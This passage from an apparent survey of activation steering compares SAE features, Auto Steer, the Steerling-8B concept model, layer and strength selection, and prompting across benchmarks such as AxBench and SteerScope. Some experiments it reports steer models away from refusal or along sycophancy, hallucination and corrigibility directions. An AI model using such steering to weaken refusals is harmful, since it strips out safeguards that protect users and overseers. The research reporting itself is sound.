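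They call the first an input feature and the second an output feature, and they score every feature for both roles. The input score takes the tokens on which a feature is most active and finds what fraction of them appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. The output score measures whether turning the feature up makes those 20 tokens more likely. The software gives the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", applies a large push and computes

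S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered), with P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. For the hair feature, the input score is 0 and the output score is 0.81.

In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did could be awkward to use. For example, turning up a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

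Filtering features by output score improved the choice of controls. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how often the feature's listed tokens appeared. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Removing features with an output score below 0.01 discarded about 60% of the total and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Using only features from late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so layer depth alone does not explain the score's benefit.

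Some of this gain is built in, since the score and the test both depend on the same 20 tokens. Filtering also helped on AxBench, a more independent check that uses a model judge, but part of the reported two- to threefold gain was already present when Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without a filter. The method also seems best suited to concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as hair. It is much harder to list 20 tokens that would show a reply is tactful.

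One feature may also be too narrow. A large dictionary often splits a concept among several similar features, and a search that ranks features by their statistical association with a behaviour may return only some of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using the top-ranked features was not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features close to the direction of a linear probe for the behaviour steered about as well, which suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. The control is then a weighted sum of several directions, which lacks some of the appeal of a single named feature.

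### What automatic feature steering gained and cost

The interpretability company Goodfire automated the whole search in its product Auto Steer. The user types a request such as "be funny". The software generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, optimises an activity value for each feature and returns a short list of features with their values.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer with 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. They compared it with an unsteered control, with a prompt that stated the request, and with both methods together. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored that writing for the requested behaviour and for coherence, each on a five-point scale.

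| Model and measure | Control | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but it made the models much less accurate. The smaller model's accuracy was 66% with prompting and 46% with Auto Steer. Compared with the control, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

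The averages combine very different results for different requests. With Auto Steer, the smaller model answered 60.8% of questions correctly when the request was to be concise and 61.4% when it was to be persuasive, but only 32.2% for humour and 24.7% for being educational. Academic questions already elicit formal and analytical answers, so requests for those styles required little change. Humour was almost absent from the control answers, so Auto Steer had to move the output much further from the model's normal style.

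Sprejer and colleagues conclude that plain prompting offers the best balance. That's fair advice for a user who must preserve accuracy, but the prompts barely changed the behaviour. They raised the average score by 0.2 for the smaller model and by 0.02 for the larger one, and an instruction with so little effect will seldom lower accuracy much. The accuracy figures also count any answer without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the loss may come from text that broke down before the model gave an answer, rather than from an inability to work the answer out.

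The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of steering strength, because Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default setting. In Anthropic's test of 29 features, steering did little damage at moderate strengths and a lot at high ones, so a lower setting of Auto Steer might have kept some of the behaviour with less damage. Their results are good evidence against trusting the default, but weaker evidence that feature steering always does this much damage.

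Other tests also found drawbacks. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a smaller comparison with 10 goals and 30 prompts, found that Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the target behaviour than prompting. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which used a different model, Phi-3 Mini, and a different way of finding features, found that steering made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

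### Public tools in late 2026

Ember, Goodfire's online service for developers, offered feature steering for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to its *Quickstart*, developers could search for features, edit them, see which were active in their own data and save the edited model as a variant. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, Goodfire argued for the product partly on the value of sliders. A prompt can ask for a concise answer, but a slider can vary a feature's strength continuously, and Goodfire showed a chart in which response length changed with that strength. In February 2026 the company added a notice to the same page that its SAE demonstration and its API had been deprecated, without giving a reason there. Its newer product, Silico, is an agent-based platform for machine learning research. It costs enterprise customers $1,000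 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

Neuronpedia is open source, still active and includes a steering tool. In August 2026 it announced a new software engine for this kind of work. It also hosts a demonstration, made with Anthropic, that compares an ordinary Llama 70B with one whose activations are capped along the Assistant Axis. An interactive article from Google PAIR, a research group at Google, is a gentler introduction for beginners. It has a map of 16,384 Gemma features that readers can search by label, and an embedded Neuronpedia demonstration in which they can change a feature's strength. Much of the map concerns programming, so someone looking for a control over tone may find fewer candidates than its size suggests.

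### Models trained with named concepts

An SAE describes an already trained model and may not contain the concept a user wants. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, instead chose the concepts first and trained a language model to use them. It released the weights of this 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026 (announced in *Steerling-8B*, 2026).

The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the company built the concept list. Software extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into 33,732 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. The model has an extra module between its last layer and its output, which splits the final activation into three parts:

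h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions of the named concepts, u is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is the remainder. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens hidden at random positions in a text. Its training objective rewards both recovering the hidden tokens and activating the right named concepts for each passage. The final step from activation to token scores is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each token's score.

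The software steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the activations from a chosen layer onward. It adjusts the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. This would be useful for a panel of sliders, because setting any slider to the same position would have a roughly similar effect.

Turning a concept down was harder than turning it up. Subtracting the direction for publishing lowered the scores of words such as "Publisher", but it also raised the scores of unrelated tokens that happened to point the other way, including "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore lowers the scores of tokens that point towards the concept and leaves the others unchanged. Any slider that works by subtraction could have the same problem at its negative end.

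*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the company's own test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The technical report's instructions to the model judge use a scale from 0 to 2, on which a concept score of 1 means weak or indirect evidence of the concept. The effect is therefore clear but not strong, although Nguyen describes both scores as high after steering. Nguyen gives no comparison with a prompt that asks for the concept.

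Guide Labs also reports that the concept module accounts for over 84% of the contribution to token scores. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance, so the share that a user could control by name must be smaller. In a shorter training run without the remainder, ε, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% when ε was kept.

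In a LessWrong post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts driving its decisions. The linear output step partly answers this, because it makes a concept's direct effect on each token exactly known. But knowing that effect does not show why the earlier layers activated the concept, or whether they used the same information in some other form. The technical report also describes a related problem, concept leakage, in which training for better predictions causes a concept's activation to carry extra information. Guide Labs tried to limit this by replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during part of the training. If leakage remains, a slider named before training could still adjust information that its name does not describe.

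## Choosing the layer and the strength

All the methods described so far produce a direction. Using it also requires choosing a layer to add it to and a strength to multiply it by. The right layer and strength depend on the model and the behaviour, so settings copied from another project often fail.

### The best layer varies

*TopoSteer* (2026) gives an example from one model, Llama-8B-Instruct. Adding a mean-difference vector barely changed performance at an early layer, improved it at layer 15, and worsened it at some other layers. Perhaps the early layers have not yet computed the property, while the last layers leave the model too little computation to use it.

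The best layer also changes with the behaviour and the model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in a Qwen model and 10 in a Llama model. For toxicity, it was 10 in the Qwen model and 20 in the Llama model. The middle of a model is a sensible place to start, but the choice needs to be tested.

Even for one behaviour in one model, the best layer may vary from question to question. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) applied CAA to 13 behaviours and identified the most effective layer for each question. On average, it was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and 6.5 from it in Qwen-1.5-14B (40 layers). Steering each question at its best layer made the answers 55% more responsive to the strength setting in Llama and 86% more in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked the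 layers after seeing the results. They also trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and it consistently did better than a fixed layer.

Steering at every layer in turn to find the best one takes time. *TopoSteer* proposes predicting good layers without trial runs, using the pair differences a developer has already collected to make the vector.

### Relative dose

A raw strength is hard to interpret. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which concerns sycophancy, tried strengths of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because the Qwen model's activations were smaller. A useful number has to take this difference into account. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does so with a relative dose, the size of the added vector divided by the typical size of the residual stream at that layer:

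η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here α is the strength, ‖v‖ is the length (norm) of the steering direction, and r is the average length of the unsteered activations. With a strength of 2, a direction of length 4 and activations of average length 40, the dose is 2 × 4 / 40 = 0.2. If the activations had an average length of 400, the same strength and direction would give a dose of 0.02.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, uses a similar scale. They steered a model with 1,000 SAE features, one at a time, each at 0.4 times the typical activation size. In their experience, for most features, this strength was a good compromise between producing interesting behaviour and keeping the text coherent.

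### Signs of excessive strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains mathematically why steering too strongly breaks a model. Before a transformer turns its final activation into token scores, it rescales the activation to a standard size. If the added vector is very large, the rescaled activation contains almost nothing else.

The two-number activations used earlier show the effect. Suppose two prompts give the activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which point 53 degrees apart. Adding the direction (0.93, 0.37) at strength 100 gives (94, 40) and (96, 38), which are less than 2 degrees apart, so the later layers can hardly distinguish the two prompts. As the strength increases without limit, the token scores come to depend only on the steering direction, and the same few tokens are the most probable whatever the user asked. When Taimeskhanov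 and colleagues steered towards joy at strength 200, the top tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

At low strengths the damage grows slowly. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the loss in predicting ordinary text is roughly

ΔCE ≈ c · α²

for small α, where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, and c is never negative. Doubling a small strength therefore makes the loss about four times as large. The probability of the target concept meanwhile follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the same two shapes, though the concept curve sometimes dipped where punctuation took over the output. There is usually a range in which the concept is clear and the text still reads well, but its position varies from prompt to prompt.

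Above that range, repetition is the most obvious symptom. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a small Llama model endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* while steering makes the prose calmer or stormier. One passage degenerated into repeating the word "sailors". In another, the story switched from Conrad's ship to two characters called Kael and Lyra under twin moons, and in a third, the model broke off to give a suicide hotline number.

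Steering did not cause all of this. The model was also continuing from its own output for hundreds of passages, and a model judge marked 50% of passages as degenerate without steering, compared with 65% under steering with fixed settings. Stories drifted off topic under every method, but chatbot messages appeared almost only in steered text.

Short multiple-choice tests can miss other symptoms. A steered model may invent facts, and in Raj's experiments this happened slightly more often even with vectors meant to reduce it. It may also fail to stop writing. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination.

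A search that maximises only the target effect may choose a setting that produces broken text. Wei and colleagues scored storminess with a linear probe, which they note could rate a degenerate passage as extremely stormy. They therefore used a model to score coherence separately and discarded settings that failed.

### Choosing a strength within a budget

The simplest way to combine the two measures is to set a minimum quality and steer as strongly as possible without falling below it. The OpenAI researchers tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of their 40 most promising features and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent. Heyman and Vandeputte used a binary search, which tests the midpoint of the range from 0 to 10 and keeps the upper half if the text is more coherent than required, or the lower half if it is not. Repeating this ten times narrows the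 range to about 0.01. Binary search needs fewer trials than a fine grid, but it can settle on the wrong strength if coherence doesn't fall steadily as strength rises.

Coherence is a weak safeguard, since fluent text can be wrong. Raj set a capability budget, the largest loss on chosen ability tests that a user of steering will accept. His procedure runs in this order:

1. Split the data. One part of each behaviour's examples serves to build the vector, another to choose the setting and the last to test it. For sycophancy the parts have 900, 300 and 300 examples; for corrigibility, only 204, 68 and 68. The ability tests also have separate questions for selection and for the final check.
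2. Scan the layers. Build a CAA vector at every layer and steer at −1 and +1. Take the layer with the widest gap in behaviour between the two, test the nine layers centred on it at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and choose the one with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. Sweep the strengths at the chosen layer, measuring accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
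4. Apply the budget. Discard every strength that might cost too much accuracy on any of the three tests, and choose the remaining one with the largest gain in behaviour. A strength of zero always qualifies.
5. Freeze the layer and the strength.
6. Test the frozen setting on the held-out examples and questions. A failure does not lead to another search.

Measured accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, so in step 4 Raj resampled the questions 10,000 times and calculated a lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. If steering lowered measured accuracy by 1.3 points but the bound was −2.6, a 2-point budget would rule that strength out.

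The invented example below shows how the budget determines the choice. Gains are increases in the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points. The three middle columns give lower bounds on the change in accuracy, also in percentage points.

| Strength | Behaviour gain | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Budgets that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 3 and 5 |
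| 0.5 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.9 | 3 and 5 |
| 1.5 | 14 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | −6.2 | −5.5 | −7.9 | None |

The selected strength is 0.5 with a 1-point budget, 1 with a 3-point budget, and 1.5 with a 5-point budget. A strength of 2 has the largest effect on behaviour but exceeds all three budgets. The test that limits the strength also changes, from ARC-Challenge at strength 1 to HellaSwag at 1.5. In Raj's data, the limiting test varied between models, which is a reason to set limits for several tests at once.

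A slider could use these limits as its end stops. Raj selects a strength separately for each direction, so the two stops may have to be at different distances from zero.

The procedure chooses the layer only by its effect on behaviour, so it would miss a layer that gave a slightly smaller gain but reduced accuracy much less.

### What held up on new data

Raj ran the procedure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering each of the seven behaviours from the original CAA research both up and down, for a total of 56 combinations. The chosen layers fell in a narrow band in each model. In the three models with 32 layers, they were layers 11 to 13 (Llama 2), 12 to 16 (Llama 3.1) and 13 to 15 (Mistral). In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they were layers 17 to 19, about two-thirds of the way through.

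The effect of steering on behaviour carried over almost unchanged to new examples. Across 109 distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the held-out data.

Accuracy was harder to protect. With a 1-point budget, the procedure left 32 of the 56 combinations unsteered because no useful strength qualified. Of the other 24 settings, 9 (37.5%) passed the held-out tests for both behaviour and accuracy. With a 3-point budget, 40 of 55 (72.7%) passed, and with a 5-point budget, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. Part of this improvement comes from the final test, which is easier to pass with a looser budget. Going from 3 to 5 points added few usable settings, though it may allow stronger ones.

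The 1-point budget is hard to meet even for a harmless control. Suppose steering turns 45 wrong answers right and 45 right answers wrong on a test of 1,500 questions. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is more than a point below zero, so the control fails. Raj acknowledges that low survival at this budget may reflect such uncertainty as much as real damage, and larger test sets would help separate the two.

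Raj also tested whether any push of the same size would change the answers. For every setting, he tried 20 random directions of the same length. He also made 20 directions from the same examples with the positive and negative labels shuffled. In each model, both kinds had an average effect close to zero, between −0.011 and 0.009. He then used a comparison based on SteerCheck, a method for auditing steering vectors, in which he adjusted random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. These directions also had little effect on the target, so the real vector's effect depends on its learned direction.

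The shuffled directions vary somewhat in their effects. The real vector outperformed nearly all of its shuffled versions in 72.5% of settings, a lower share than against plain random directions. A shuffled direction can keep part of the behaviour by chance, but it can point either way, so these effects cancel in the average.

Steering one behaviour also changed others, and the same dose had different effects at different layers. Raj tested a fixed dose of 0.2 at seven depths in each model. The average side effect was a change in probability of about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. In the three 32-layer models, 42% is also the depth that the search chose most often, so the layers that offer the best control may also be the ones where behaviours are most entangled. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors only modestly predicted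 whether steering one would raise or lower the other, and barely predicted by how much.

The budget protected only the abilities that Raj included in it. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. That estimate is rough, because he used just 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions. The models also became worse at predicting Wikipedia passages, especially at higher doses. The protected tests ask a model to choose among ready-made answers, whereas GSM8K requires it to write out several steps under steering. One mistake can make the final answer wrong, which may explain the greater damage. A user who cares about mathematics should include a mathematics test in the budget, and may find other useful tests in suites such as SteerScope, which compares the effects and side effects of steering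 methods.

For a writing tool, the open-ended answers matter more than the multiple-choice ones. Raj gave the models 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, again at the 3-point settings, and a model judge scored from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
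| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering could both increase and reduce, as a slider should. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. The hallucination vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions, including in most of the conditions on TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions. A developer who had tested only multiple-choice questions would have labelled the slider's lower end "fewer invented facts", which these scores contradict.

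Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so the small differences for refusal and hallucination should be read with caution. The scores also exclude some of the worst failures, 12 sets of answers in which Llama 3.1 never stopped writing. Larger models may tolerate steering better or worse, and other ways of making vectors may have different limits.

### Settings in two public projects

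Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, runs a public playground called Steer. A visitor names a concept, the software builds a vector from about 70 contrasting pairs, and the visitor chats with the steered model. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes how the developers chose the settings, including the ones that failed.

They began with Qwen 2.5 7B, found three strengths that worked for the concept "Ramp", and used the same three for every other concept. A strength that gently moved the model towards expense management could make it incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. Steering too strongly also made the model switch to Mandarin, so an English answer steered towards pizza might have half a sentence of Mandarin in the middle.

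The team then moved to Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and found the Qwen settings far too strong for it. They ran a new search over eight sets of layers and five strengths, testing each combination on four concepts and eight prompts, and had a model judge score the 1,280 generations. Steering five layers spread across the middle of the model gave no broken answers even at the highest strength, 0.75, while steering twelve adjacent late layers gave 83% broken answers at 0.55.

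This comparison varies both depth and total dose, because the software adds the vector at every chosen layer, so twelve layers receive a larger total dose than five. But a block of twelve middle layers gave only 13% broken answers at 0.75, so depth clearly mattered too. The attention in the five successful layers also covers the whole conversation instead of only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Ramp Labs considers this wider attention important, but describes the result as a practical default for the few concepts it tested.

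Visitors choose between low, medium and strong presets, which for Gemma are strengths of 0.55, 0.75 and 1. The strong preset is above the highest strength in the published search, though Ramp says it calibrated the presets on a range of concepts. Ramp also found that abstract concepts such as absurdism tended to produce shorter vectors than concrete ones such as marine biology, so the same preset adds a larger vector for some concepts than for others. Rescaling every vector to the same length would remove that difference, although vectors of equal length might still affect the model to different degrees.

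For their *Typhoon* installation, Wei and colleagues kept eight combinations of layer and strength that had passed the coherence check. For each new passage, the software generates one candidate with each combination and keeps the one whose storminess, as measured by the probe, is closest to the target. Over whole runs, the storminess of the text had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the target, compared with 0.80 when the software used one preselected setting for each target level. This result is somewhat circular because the same probe selects the passages and scores them. But when the artist who had set the targets rated shuffled passages without their context, his ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the targets.

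The method generates eight candidates for every passage it keeps, and it did not prevent degenerate text. Wei and colleagues added a second probe to reject broken candidates, which reduced the share of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three in runs where the model's context included its last 100 passages. The text also followed the intended storm less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.96 to 0.79.

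## Deciding between steering and prompting

Finding a good layer and strength takes many trial runs, and steering is worth this effort only if it does something better than a prompt would. A prompt needs no vector and no access to the model's internals. In the tests of Auto Steer, plain prompts preserved accuracy far better than feature steering, but they barely changed the model's behaviour. Prompting tends to do better in broader comparisons, though some newer steering methods now match it on the best-known benchmark.

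### AxBench

That benchmark is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It covers two layers in each of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are text labels for SAE features, such as references to legal terminology.

For every concept, the researchers used each method to work the concept into the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. The prompting baseline was simple: a language model turned the concept into an instruction, and the software put this in front of the user's request. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

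S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but if any rating is zero, the score is zero. For example, a fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the user's question, rated 2, 0 and 2, scores zero, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

The steering methods had the advantage of a tuned strength. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Prompting had no strength to tune but still had the highest average score across the four layers, 0.894. LoReFT, which AxBench counts as fine-tuning although it edits activations, scored 0.741, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. Adding a mean-difference vector scored 0.239, and steering with an SAE feature scored 0.165. Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

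SAEs did so badly partly because of their automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues note tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties. If a label is wrong, the feature will produce the wrong concept however well it steers. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in example texts lowered the average slightly, to 0.157. Fine-tuning has the advantage of training directly on answers containing the concept, while prompting relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

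Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score. But LoRA is well behind prompting on AxBench, so better labels seem to close much, but not all, of the gap between SAEs and prompting.

AxBench's concepts also suit prompting because each comes with a written description that can be used in a prompt. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether steering helps with a quality that people recognise but struggle to name. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very fine-grained and that the test instructions were sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts.

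The benchmark also can't easily rank methods for users who need nearly flawless text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reran it on 50 concepts and three models with a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 changed the results little, but at 1.7 no concept passed for every method and model, so there were no concepts left on which to compare them all.

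### The methods that passed prompting

Several later methods have beaten the original prompting score on at least one of the two models. The table gives scores at layer 20, for concepts from the methods' training data and instructions that were not in it.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
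| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| RePS, best version for each model | 0.805 | 0.892 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains an intervention to make answers with the concept more probable than answers without it. RePS scored higher than prompting only on the smaller model. HyperSteer, which generates a vector from a written description, scored slightly higher than prompting on both models. On concepts absent from its training, however, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934 on the two models, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091.

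FLAS, introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is the only method in the table that also beat prompting on new concepts. It uses a trained network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves each activation in three small steps, recalculating the direction at each step. It scored 1.015 and 1.113 on new concepts, but its lead over prompting on the larger model was only 0.02. It also needed a lot of training data. On the smaller model, a version trained on 1,900 concepts scored below prompting and one trained on 5,500 scored above it. The published scores come from a version trained on about 16,000.

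Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR models to imitate a prompt's effect on activations. The models did best when they steered at every layer. They outperformed prompting because they expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. PSR learns from a prompt, so someone must be able to write that prompt first.

### Counting more side effects

AxBench checks an answer's relevance and fluency but not, for instance, whether steering has made the model worse at arithmetic. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a broader test suite, SteerScope, and used it to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. Of these methods, 19 act on activations, two are forms of prompting and two are forms of fine-tuning.

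One of its 15 metrics measures the target effect. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, common misconceptions, language understanding, mathematics, compliance with checkable instructions, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmless requests. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how many training examples it needs and how much the choice of examples matters.

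To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of the metric's range and take the average:

side effect = (1/11) Σ (x₀ − x) / s

Here x₀ is the unsteered model's score on a metric, x is the steered model's score, and s is the metric's range. For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. A fall of 10 percentage points in knowledge accuracy counts as 0.10, as does a fall of 0.2 on the two-point fluency scale.

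At every strength tested, whenever an activation method had a stronger target effect than prompting, it also had larger combined side effects. For example, on 50 concepts with the 9-billion-parameter model, PSR at every layer improved the AxBench-style overall score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting. It raised the concept rating by 1.41 points, compared with 1.08 for prompting, but lowered relevance by 0.20, compared with 0.04. The full set of tests also showed side effects averaging 0.12, or 12% of each metric's range.

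Steering may still be better for some purposes. PSR reached a target effect that the standard prompt did not, and a user might accept the extra damage to get it. The result rules out only a steering method that beats prompting on both target effect and damage.

The finding also depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of cases on both models. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting, and should look at those metrics instead of the average. An average can also hide a loss on one test if another test improves.

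The models are a more serious limitation. Both date from 2024, and the larger has 9 billion parameters. Prompting scored much better on the larger model than on the smaller one in AxBench, so it may be stronger still on current models, which follow instructions better. But larger models may also degrade less under steering, and SteerScope does not show which effect matters more. Every single-layer method steered at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through one model and 48% through the other. The best layer varies by behaviour, so some of the simpler methods might have done better at another layer.

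Finally, the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency come from the same model judge as in AxBench. In a small check there, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as closely as two people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). That is adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of concepts, but it gives little reason to trust the rating of any single answer.

### The same control in another language

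Yang and colleagues also took controls trained on English examples and applied them to the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They define retention as

retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English

where the gain is the improvement in the AxBench-style score over the unsteered model in that language. A retention of 1 means that the benefit carries over in full. The concept and relevance figures below are for Gemma-2-2B.

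| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Relevance loss: English / other | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

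On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its benefit in other languages, while the mean-difference vector kept less than half. The vector added as much of the concept as it did in English, but the answers became much less relevant and less fluent. A developer who checked only whether a slider still added the concept in Korean would miss this. With FLAS, the concept itself appeared less often.

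The gap between prompting and the mean-difference vector nearly disappeared on the larger model, where retention was 0.95 for prompting and 0.88 for the vector. The contrast between 1.00 and 0.46 came from one 2-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for steering in general. FLAS was also at a disadvantage throughout SteerScope, which trained it on 500 concepts, far fewer than it needed to outperform prompting in Jin and colleagues' tests.

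### Steering and prompting together

Most AxBench concepts are narrow topics. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied controls closer to those a writing tool might offer. They used mean-difference vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, building each vector from 100 contrasting pairs and trying steering strengths from −5 to 5.

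In the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, steering moved sentiment further than prompting did. Summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt for optimism and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. However, prompting for complex language made the summaries harder to read than steering did. In larger models, the two methods gave about equal control.

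Strong steering made the model invent facts in its summaries that fit the steering target, such as happy events that were not in the article. Even stronger steering made it repeat words associated with that target. Summary quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, and earlier for toxicity, which the models' safety training discourages. Readability steering led to fewer invented facts than sentiment steering, perhaps because simplifying a sentence does not require changing the events it describes. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

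Combining steering and prompting gave the strongest control. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by 0.5, but with a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. The lower strength avoids much of the damage to the text. Braun and colleagues found that the combination offered the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it made the text worse than steering alone did.

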